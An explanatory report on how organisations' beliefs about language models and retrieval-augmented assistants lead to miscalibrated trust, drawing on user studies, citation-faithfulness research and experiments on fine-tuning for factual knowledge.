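# How deployers' beliefs about language models distort their trust in them

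## What calibrated trust means and how a document-grounded system works

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text before it. Many organisations connect these models to their own files so that employees can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers from the documents. Suppose a company sets up such an assistant for questions about leave, expenses and travel. Before anyone uses it, someone has to decide whether staff must check all, some or none of its answers against the policy. The assistant saves little time if staff check every answer, but if they check none, an employee will eventually act on a wrong one, for example by planning a month of leave that the company never granted.

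The deployer makes that decision. This is the person or organisation that puts a language model to use and sets its tasks, its limits and the checks on it. A deployer may not have built the model or ever type a question into it, but can still be held responsible for what it produces. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

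### Beliefs, trust and reliance

A deployer rarely has error figures for a new assistant, so they have to rely on some picture of how it works, which psychologists call a mental model. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) contrasts this with the accurate and complete description that an engineer or a teacher would draw up. A mental model is usually inaccurate and incomplete, but it only has to work well enough for its owner to predict what the device will do.

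Norman watched people do arithmetic on three kinds of pocket calculator. Only the simplest kind needed clearing before a new problem, yet people cleared all three, often pressing the button several times. Most of them had used several machines and mixed up which rule went with which, so they followed one rule for all of them to avoid having to remember. The extra key presses took almost no effort. A deployer who has used a search engine, a chatbot and a document assistant can mix up the rules in the same way, with more serious consequences.

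A related concept is the folk theory, an informal and often half-unspoken explanation of how a technology works that guides how people act towards it. Lin sorts the common folk theories about language models into six misconceptions and points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it. An engineer can hold a correct technical account and a folk theory at the same time.

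*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with automatic systems, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case acting on the system's output. Beliefs shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, but the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An employee with forty requests waiting may copy the assistant's answer while distrusting it, so a log of what staff did is weak evidence of what they believed.

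Lee and See say that trust in a machine is based on three kinds of information: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why somebody built it). People also infer one kind from another, which is how a folk theory can distort trust. A deployer who thinks the assistant can only repeat what is in the documents (a belief about process) will conclude that errors must be very rare (a belief about performance) without having checked how often they occur.

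Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system alone for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

### Measuring the gap

Calibration becomes easier to discuss with a number attached:

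calibration gap = believed accuracy − measured accuracy

A positive gap means the deployer trusts the system too much, and a negative gap means they trust it too little. Suppose a deployer expects the policy assistant to be right 90% of the time, whatever the question. The assistant scores 98% on questions that a single document answers, but 70% on questions that require combining several documents, such as whether unpaid leave counts towards the service an employee needs for a bonus. The gaps are 90 − 98 = −8 points and 90 − 70 = +20 points, so the same belief leads the deployer to trust the assistant too little on the first kind of question and far too much on the second.

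An overall score can hide this. If five questions in seven are single-document lookups, overall accuracy is (5 × 98 + 2 × 70) / 7 = 90%, exactly as the deployer expected. In 700 questions, the deployer expects 70 errors and gets 70. But the deployer expects 50 of them among the 500 lookups and 20 among the 200 combined questions, and the actual numbers are 10 and 60. Checking 200 answers at random would cover about 20 of the errors, while checking the answers to the 200 combined questions would cover 60.

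Trust here lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and here trust stays the same although capability varies by 28 points. Specificity is whether people trust the right part of the system at the right time. Functional specificity would mean having separate expectations for lookups and for combined questions. Temporal specificity would mean trusting answers about leave a little less after the leave policy changes, until somebody updates the files.

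"Calibration gap" also has another meaning in the research literature. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns. Participants saw answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old models by now, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, their estimates were mostly too high. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, their ratings favoured the right one about 59 or 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for chance and 75 to 78 for the models' own probabilities. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

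Those participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and a personnel manager reading answers about leave would presumably do better. Still, a deployer who spends an afternoon judging whether an assistant's answers sound right is doing roughly what the participants did.

### How the system produces an answer

Most folk theories about these assistants concern where the answers come from, so the actual procedure matters. It begins with pretraining, in which developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure adjusts the model's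 weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers may use pairs of instructions and good responses, or people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the weights set during pretraining rather than adding a separate layer. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so employees' questions to the assistant don't alter them.

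Information can therefore sit in three places, which Lin calls parametric, contextual and external memory. Parametric memory is what the weights hold, a lossy compression of the training text. Contextual memory is the text in the model's current input, including the question, the conversation so far, and anything else the software has put there. External memory is everything stored outside the model, such as the company's policy files. If the company raises parental leave from 12 weeks to 16 and somebody saves the new policy in the right folder, the external store is up to date, but the weights haven't changed. The model can use the new rule only when the software copies it into the input.

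Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual way of doing that copying. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes the common form, which for the policy assistant would run like this:

1. The software extracts the text of the policy files and splits it into short passages, called chunks, often with a small overlap so that a sentence at the edge keeps some of its surroundings.
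2. A separate program, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these in an index.
3. An employee asks how long parental leave is. The embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the software searches the index for the chunks whose vectors are most similar.
4. The software inserts those chunks into the language model's input, next to the question.
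5. The language model generates an answer, token by token, from everything in that input.
6. The system attaches citations that link statements in the answer to chunks.

The first two steps happen before anyone asks a question. As Weber notes, the language model has no part in the third step and receives whatever the search returns. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) therefore treats the search as the system's main decision point. The filtering can be severe. A sample program in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) fetches 200 candidate passages and by default uses eight for an answer.

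The sixth step is optional. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a review of 134 papers on text generation with evidence, points out that standard RAG does not supply references by itself, so designers have to add a mechanism for them. Often they just instruct the model to put a source number after each sentence, and the model generates that number the same way it generates the words.

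Newer systems follow a less fixed order of steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pipelines, where the designer sets the sequence beforehand, from agents, where the model chooses as it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, are agents.

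*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, compares RAG to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. The advantage is that the model can work from the full text of the relevant page instead of an imprecise trace of it in the weights. However, the model can still get the answer wrong in several ways.

### Correct, faithful and properly cited

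The company that raised parental leave to 16 weeks has in its files both the new policy and an old handbook that gives the figure as 12. When an employee asks about parental leave, the search returns a page of the old handbook and a page about train fares. The assistant answers that parental leave is 12 weeks and links that statement to the page about train fares.

The answer is incorrect, since the true figure is 16 weeks. It is still faithful, because the handbook page gives 12 weeks and faithfulness requires only that the supplied documents support the answer, whether or not it is true. Its attribution is wrong, because the page it cites doesn't mention leave. An attribution error is a citation that doesn't exist or doesn't support its claim, or a missing citation where a claim needs one. Correcting the citation would make the answer properly cited, but the figure would still be wrong.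 If the assistant had answered 16 weeks and cited the handbook, the answer would have been correct but neither faithful nor properly attributed.

An automatic faithfulness check can therefore reassure an employee about a false statement. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) built a search assistant that displayed the result of such a check as a yes or no, below the question of whether the response was in the source documents. For the answer about 12 weeks, a flag working as intended would show "yes".

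Some researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that the model relied on the document it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this citation faithfulness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and found it lacking in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with tighter controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. Citations switched this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for about 3% on a set drawn from the web.

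The model was small, and the test documents contained planted phrases, which real documents usually don't, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary citations mislead people. An employee who follows a link and finds the current leave rule has what they need, regardless of how the model chose the link. The finding matters more for a deployer who treats citations as a record of how the model reached its answer.

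"Hallucination" is the least settled term. Roughly, it means output presented as fact that is false or unsupported, but *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, separates departures from the facts of the world from departures from the input. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that any definition has to state what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. The answer about 12 weeks contains a hallucination when judged against the company's current rules, but not when judged against the old handbook. The choice of standard also determines what "measured accuracy" means in the calibration gap, and a deployer who expects 90% correct answers learns little from a vendor's faithfulness score.

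Vendors have also used the word in different ways. Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or if it falsely claims that a source supports it. They report that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to reserve the term for invented cases and statutes, while another applied it to any plausible but completely false response. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which in the narrowest sense meant that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked its tool for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered one that another judge had written, with a link to the real case.

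## Finding out what deployers believe

Claims such as "hallucination-free" matter because people form their beliefs about a system partly from the words they hear about it. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants worked out their own meanings for terms like "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and compared chatbots to familiar objects. Their folk theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what to expect from it, and shaped how they used it. Deployers can draw on the same sources, and they also hear sales presentations.

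### Users who picture a search engine

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. Nearly half (45%) answered that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the accurate option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Mishra, who analysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), found that regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the accurate option and 44% choosing the database. Frequent users did know more about how models learn to write, so the misunderstanding seems to be specifically about how AI produces an answer.

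Mishra suspects that people who picture a language model as a database trust its answers too much. This is plausible, but the analysis includes no data on it. Also, the survey covers the general public, and people who buy software for a living might understand the models better.

In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman and colleagues (2025) had 24 people carry out four information-seeking tasks with Gent, an agent that breaks a problem into actions, gives a reason for each one, consults outside information and cites its sources. Participants mostly thought of Gent as a kind of search, and many had little idea of how the language model affected what it did. A later summary, *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*, describes the participants as staff of a large international technology company, who might be expected to know more about language models. It reports that 17 of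 the 24 talked about search, while nine mentioned language models or similar concepts.

Counts like these are a rough measure, because a person can know that a system contains a language model without mentioning it. The description was right that Gent searched, but it left out the model that chose the actions and wrote the answer. Someone who pictures Gent this way will expect a search engine's errors, such as an irrelevant or outdated page, and may not think to check whether the model has summarised a good page wrongly. Participants judged accuracy partly by a response's style or length, and according to the summary they were often highly confident in wrong responses.

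The 16 people in the study by Degachi and colleagues regularly used chatbots for searching and rated their own technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Most could describe a chatbot in general terms as a statistical model trained on a large body of text from the internet. But when they talked about a particular answer, they often described a database that the system searches or filters. One participant said first that the system calculates the probability of the next word, and then that it finds matching resources in a database and tries to assemble a response from them.

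Such accounts can be compatible for a system with retrieval, because it searches an index and also predicts words, though Degachi and colleagues treat them as contradictory. Participants didn't understand how the two connect. Eleven were unclear about how the data, the model and the question combine to produce a response, and few could use their general knowledge to explain a single result. One had noticed very different answers at night and wondered whether website traffic was the reason. A deployer needs to understand this connection to find out why an assistant gave a wrong answer.

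### What links and search queries teach people

The obvious remedy is to show people more of the system's workings, and Degachi and colleagues tried it. Each participant used four versions of a search assistant built on GPT-4, which is now an old model. The first version showed only the answer. The second added links to sources, the third added the search query the software had written, and the fourth added the yes-or-no faithfulness check.

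Participants liked the links and often used them to check answers or read further, but most didn't conclude from them that the assistant had just searched the web. Some had seen other chatbots invent links or attach them after writing the answer, so they weren't sure how these links had contributed to the answer. Three people with a fuller mental model inferred a search from the links, and in two cases the query and the links together suggested it.

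Mean satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.0 for the answer alone and 4.6, 3.4 and 4.3 for the three versions that added information. The researchers suggest that the extra information made people more aware of errors. This is hard to establish from their data, because everyone saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness could have produced the same pattern. There were also only 16 people, and their ratings varied widely. But if the researchers are right, a deployer who took the links out because ratings had fallen would remove something useful.

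This group also distrusted the assistants a good deal. Participants became suspicious when an answer surprised them, even if it was correct and they knew little about the subject. Only one said they had become less careful about checking by the end.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, found nearly the reverse. They asked 20 university students to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out with Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they had to check the citations. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. The two studies used different assistants, and their participants differed in age, training and experience, so neither result reliably predicts how a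 particular company's staff will treat citations.

The students' beliefs about how Copilot worked also changed what they typed. Some wrote long, descriptive prompts because they thought a detailed prompt brings a detailed answer. Others split the task into short prompts because they thought details get lost in long ones. None of the students mentioned learning from the vendor's guidance. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they frequently blamed their own wording. This last habit is a concern for deployers because an employee who thinks they asked badly has no reason to report an error.

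### People who choose and approve systems

The samples so far consist of users, and all except the survey's are small. None of these researchers set out to recruit people who approve deployments. Those people have more to lose than a student planning a day out and more opportunity to question a vendor, so their beliefs could be more accurate than users' beliefs, or just different.

The fullest evidence on such people comes from *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, for which Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 people at organisations ranging from makers of training data and models to companies that use the finished product. They included product managers, legal and risk staff, engineers and executives. One product manager was considering an assistant that would answer employees' questions about personnel matters, much like the policy assistant. The manager said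 they worried that employees who didn't trust it would ignore it and flood the help desk with calls.

Deployers often trusted a system because they trusted its vendor. A product manager at a deploying organisation said that a long relationship and joint working sessions had established the vendor as an authority, then added, "Maybe it should be a 'trust but verify' situation." Five product managers were reassured that another organisation trusted the same service or vendor, or used some language model. An engineer at a vendor said that customers' trust in its older AI products carried over to the new generative features, much as Norman's participants carried a rule from one calculator to the next. Some people who tried the British government's GOV.UK Chat likewise trusted it because of the GOV.UK website's good reputation.

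Other misjudgments came from not knowing what the parts of a system do. One customer distrusted a service because they didn't realise that a separate filter could catch problems in the model's output. Some product managers and customers didn't know that vendors keep changing the components, so they never revised their trust after an update. Three developers who did know this always distrusted the service, because any update might make it worse. Running the same test questions after each update would give both groups better evidence for deciding how much to trust the service.

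Beliefs about colleagues also mattered. A product manager at a vendor admitted to an "inherent trust that it is someone else's problem down the line". A customer service agent at a vendor said its staff had no time to explain the service's limits during early test sessions, so they trusted the customer to do it. If the customer assumes the vendor has already explained the limits, the testers never hear about them.

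Some people relied on systems or organisations without trusting them. An AI governance officer at a vendor wanted the company to do more than the legal minimum, but accepted that it had to ship quickly to keep its customers and called this "survival for the company". Correcting the officer's beliefs about language models would not change this, because the pressure to ship quickly comes from competitors.

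Two thirds of the buying organisations expressed distrust of language models' capabilities, and those in banking, insurance and pharmaceuticals worried about privacy and errors. But the study's sample of deployers is limited. Of the 71 participants, 48 worked for two vendors and only 19 for organisations that bought the systems, so much of what the study reports about customers comes from people who sell to them. The researchers began recruiting through their professional network, and three of the five worked at ServiceNow, a business software company. The interviews also dealt mainly with trust and working relationships, so they are more informative about why people trusted a system than about how they thought it produced an answer.

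The practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), who evaluate products built on language models, had a more accurate general picture of the models. One called them "pretty unpredictable", and another explained that a single wrong word can undo an entire clinical report. They ran evaluations partly to learn what the models can and cannot do. People who already test their products are probably better informed than most deployers, but they can't work out which answers to check just from knowing that a model is unpredictable.

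### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin sorts beliefs like these using four distinctions. The first is between the objective that developers train a model on and the behaviour of the finished system, including its tools and filters. The second is between the range of possible outputs the model has learned and any single output. The third is between parametric, contextual and external memory. The fourth is between competence at a task and agency, meaning beliefs and intentions of one's own. Lin argues that each misconception starts from something true and then blurs one of these distinctions.

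| Misconception | What is true in it | What it blurs | Mistake that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token | The training objective and the finished system | Dismissing what the system can do with tools |
| Its output is the average of the internet | Pretraining fits a probability distribution to a huge body of text | The distribution and a single output | Assuming that bland text is inevitable, when it often comes from product settings |
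| It just memorises its training text | It can reproduce some passages word for word | The three kinds of memory | Treating all output as copied, and missing the particular places where copying is a risk |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but a product may store conversations separately | The three kinds of memory | Expecting it to learn from chats, or designing as if nothing persists |
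| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Separate filters exist, and vendors can sometimes remove them without retraining | Changes to the weights and filters outside the model | Assuming that one can undo fine-tuning at no cost |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence and agency | Treating it as an agent with beliefs, or writing off its abilities |

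Several of these beliefs lead deployers to trust a model too little. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A deployer who thought of the model as mere autocomplete would have expected GeneGPT to score as low as the others.

Many products choose partly at random among the tokens that the model rates as likely, so the same question can get different answers even when the sources haven't changed. Seymour and colleagues often met the opposite belief among their students. Distinguishing the distribution from a single output also helps with this belief, because a deployer who tries a question once and gets a good answer has seen only one output, and the next employee to ask may get a different one.

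Lin's paper is a conceptual analysis with no data of its own, and it doesn't estimate how many people, or how many deployers, hold any of the six misconceptions. Its closest thing to evidence about people who set rules is a reading of the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE and two psychology associations. SAGE warns authors that some models may have training data only up to a certain year, so their knowledge may be incomplete. Lin objects that the warning leaves out systems that look up current information. The objection is fair, but the warning is true as worded, and a sentence in a policy is weak evidence of what its writers believe.

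The taxonomy also omits the beliefs that fine-tuning teaches a model facts and that retrieval stops it making things up, both of which matter a great deal for a document assistant. The fifth of its six misconceptions is closer to the opposite of the belief about fine-tuning, since it treats fine-tuning as more superficial than it is. A deployer could avoid all six and still expect the wrong things from the policy assistant.

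### Asking one's own team

There is so little research on deployers that the people responsible for an assistant will learn more by finding out what their own colleagues believe. "Do you trust it?" is a poor first question. Balayn and colleagues avoided asking directly about trust in language models so as not to bias the answers. Their interviews also show that "it" can refer to many things, including the vendor, the model, the software around the model and AI in general, so a product manager who answers "yes" may mean that they trust the vendor.

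A general answer also hides differences between tasks, as the single 90% estimate for the policy assistant did. And the person who signed the contract has a reason to sound confident. Seven of the people Balayn and colleagues interviewed worried that they would lose their jobs if something went wrong and they were blamed.

What people report can also differ from what they do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) records satisfaction scores mostly above 4 in a user study of several chatbots. Yet even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, participants hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction isn't the same as trust, and not every answer needs checking, but a deployer can't infer from good ratings that anyone looked at the sources.

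A prediction about a specific test is more useful, because it commits a person to something that can turn out to be wrong. Each person should write theirs down before seeing any answers or hearing what colleagues think. The best tests are those for which different mental models lead to different predictions. For the policy assistant, a team could try these:

- Ask about a benefit that none of the files mentions. Someone who pictures a database will expect a reply that nothing was found, but the model may write an answer anyway.
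- Ask the same question five times. Someone who thinks the answers are stored will expect five identical replies.
- Tell the assistant in one conversation that parental leave is now 16 weeks, then ask about it from another employee's account. Someone who thinks it learns from every chat will expect it to know. It can know only if the product saved the statement and shares it between accounts.
- Save the new leave policy but leave the old handbook in the folder. Someone who assumes that the newest document wins will expect 16 weeks. A search that ranks passages only by similarity may return either document, or both.

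The team can also ask for predictions as percentages. Suppose it writes ten questions that can each be answered from a single document and ten that each require combining documents. The personnel manager predicts 95% correct on the first kind and 90% on the second, and an engineer predicts 90% and 60%. The assistant then gets all ten of the first kind right and seven of the second. The manager's calibration gaps are −5 and +20 points. The engineer's are −10 on both kinds, which means the engineer trusts the assistant too little on both.

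These gaps are rough because ten questions are far too few to measure accuracy. With seven right out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. But the two colleagues' disagreement is informative even before the test. They differ by 30 points on questions that combine documents, so they would probably also disagree about how many of those answers somebody should check.

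Predictions show what people expect but not always why, and drawings can help explain the reasons. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through a hotel booking with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, using prepared prompts so that everyone would see much the same thing. The participants then drew where their data went, thinking aloud as they drew, and answered questions about the parts. They drew ChatGPT, which relied on other companies' add-ons, more simply than Gemini, which used Google's own, and they trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more. So a neat, simple drawing doesn't prove that a colleague understands the system.

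Drawing is useful partly because people lack words for these systems. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, found that people resorted to human terms such as "thinking" and "reading" to describe how chatbots work. "It reads our policies" could mean that the policies are in the weights, that the model goes through every file for each question, or that the software gives the model a few passages. Somebody who draws the system has to decide where the files and arrows go. If the drawing has no search step between the files and the model, a good follow-up is to ask Lin's question about where the product stores information and how it reuses it.

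In the third exercise, deployers explain one past error. Degachi and colleagues' participants could often describe the system in general but couldn't explain an individual result, so a good general description isn't enough. After each task, Seymour and colleagues asked their students why Copilot had included that particular information and what it might have returned instead. Both questions work just as well for an error.

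Colleagues may disagree about why the assistant told an employee that parental leave was 12 weeks. One may explain that nobody had trained the model on the new policy, and want to pay for fine-tuning. Another may think the employee worded the question badly, and propose a course on prompting. A third may suspect that the search returned the old handbook, and want it removed from the folder. Lawyers who filed invented cases have sometimes given courts explanations of this kind, but a team can ask for them before any harm is done. It can also check them if the software records which passages it gave the model. In this case the record would contain the page from the old handbook and the page about train fares.

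## Testing the belief that fine-tuning teaches a model facts

Many people share the view of the colleague who blames the wrong answer about parental leave on a lack of training. UN Trade and Development built its own RAG assistant from free software, and Hopp (2024), in *Free to play*, considers fine-tuning as a next step. Hopp points out that with RAG the model has only the passages that the search returns, whereas a fine-tuned model would be "simultaneously aware of a large corpus of information", in this case everything the organisation has published. But Hopp adds that retrieval has often proved better for specific facts and that the best system would probably combine the two. Even so, the team also wrote software for fine-tuning models on raw text, to give them both knowledge and style.

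Red Hat's *When LLMs day dream*, an undated article from a software company that promotes its own fine-tuning tools, lists four ways to reduce hallucination. It puts fine-tuning on domain-specific knowledge first and RAG second, on the grounds that models hallucinate mainly because they lack training on such data. The article is evidence only of what buyers hear.

The assumption that models make factual errors because they lack the relevant facts is doubtful. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models from four developers descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. The models picked the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. Many of these errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so more training on those facts would not obviously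 have helped.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by the same procedure as pretraining. A company can fine-tune a model on the raw text of its policies, which researchers call continued pretraining, or on question-and-answer pairs, which they call supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose the company writes 1,000 pairs in which every answer starts with a policy number and is two sentences long. All 1,000 train the model to use that format, but perhaps two mention that parental leave is 16 weeks. Those two make "16" more likely after similar wording, but the model may not produce it when an employee phrases the question differently. This is why fine-tuning changes style, format and behaviour on a task more dependably than it stores facts.

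In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated learning the answer format from learning new facts. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, but let the training change only the attention layers, the parts of the model that pass information between tokens. The model learned to answer in the right format and got 95% of the known facts right, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. A deployer who judged the model by how its answers sounded would wrongly conclude that it had learned the new facts.

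### New facts at the expense of old ones

Most later work starts from an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). The researchers first had to establish what their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They took factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Each time they recorded the model's top answer and 16 answers that it chose partly at random, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

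- **Highly known** (24%): the top answer was always right.
- **Maybe known** (23%): the top answer was sometimes right.
- **Weakly known** (17%): the top answer was never right, but at least one of the random answers was.
- **Unknown** (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

Next they built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model on each. They tested each fine-tuned model on other questions, which it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining, and treated lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

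The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, but it had become worse at the test questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

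If half the facts in the training set are unknown to the model, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points (8.3 × 0.5). With that mix, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. When the researchers trained the model on unknown facts alone, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Even on test facts that the model had known well, accuracy fell from 96% to 56%.

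Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training set avoids most of this harm. But neither helps a deployer whose purpose is to teach the model those facts.

This result came from one model, now old, answering short questions. Kaplan and colleagues found much the same in newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't drop when the training set contained no new facts.

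They also found a remedy, called self-distillation. After one pass through the known facts, they saved a copy of the model. For the rest of training, they penalized the model whenever its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. The loss shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. So the trade-off that Gekhman and colleagues found isn't inevitable, but a deployer who buys fine-tuning as a service would need to ask whether the vendor does anything like this.

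The newer study also suggests a different explanation. Gekhman and colleagues thought that learning unknown facts probably teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places, some with names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. Teaching the model the countries of a million named places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the coded places lowered it by 4 at most. If the model were just learning to guess, the codes should have done as much damage. New facts seem instead to interfere with stored facts about similar things. Fine-tuning on a personnel handbook may cause a lot of this interference, because terms such as "parental leave" and "notice period" also appear in many other employers' policies, with different numbers.

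### Training a model to abstain

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the resulting model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model that always answered. Longer training no longer lowered accuracy for the model trained with "I don't know" answers. A deployer who fears wrong answers more than unanswered questions might well prefer that model.

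However, the training examples have to match what the particular model can answer. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, trained two versions of a small LLaMA model to abstain. The first learned from a record of which questions the small model itself had got right or wrong, and the second from a larger model's record. Because the larger model could answer more questions, its record trained the small one to attempt questions it could not answer. The second version gave 11% more right answers on average than the first, but 125% more wrong ones. These models are old, but a vendor who reuses an abstention training set after switching models could have the same problem.

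### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Hopp's team had raw documents in mind rather than question-and-answer pairs. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested training on raw documents with three small models. They collected Wikipedia articles about US events that happened after the models' training data ended, and used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions about them. Guessing would score about 25%.

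| Accuracy on recent events | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval, no fine-tuning | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Plain fine-tuning barely helped two of the models and made Llama 2 worse than guessing. The combination that Hopp recommends did worse than retrieval alone in all three models. In a separate test on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, which the models had probably met in pretraining, the combination only sometimes did better.

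The test of recent events favored retrieval, since each question came from a single passage that the search could find. It also disadvantaged fine-tuning, because the models were trained for at most five passes through the text, with only a few wordings of each fact. Accuracy rose with each added paraphrase, which suggests that ten were too few.

### When fine-tuning does add knowledge

Later researchers have gone much further with paraphrasing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that plain continued pretraining on a small collection of documents is ineffective, and generates a much larger synthetic collection from those documents before training. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages using seven prompts, which asked for formats such as a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. They trained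 Qwen2.5-7B on the rewrites and asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages.

Before training, the model got 31% right. An earlier method reached 58% with five rewrites of each passage and 71% with 27. The new method, with up to 3,200 rewrites per passage, reached 91.3%, almost the same as the 91.4% the model scored when it could read the passages. A deployer who believes that fine-tuning can't teach facts is therefore also wrong.

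This result required a training text 4,000 times as long as the original. The 200 passages come to about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a fifty-page staff handbook. Current models can read that much in a single input, so a company could include a whole handbook of this size with every question, without any training. If it fine-tuned instead, it would have to generate new rewrites and train again each time a rule changed.

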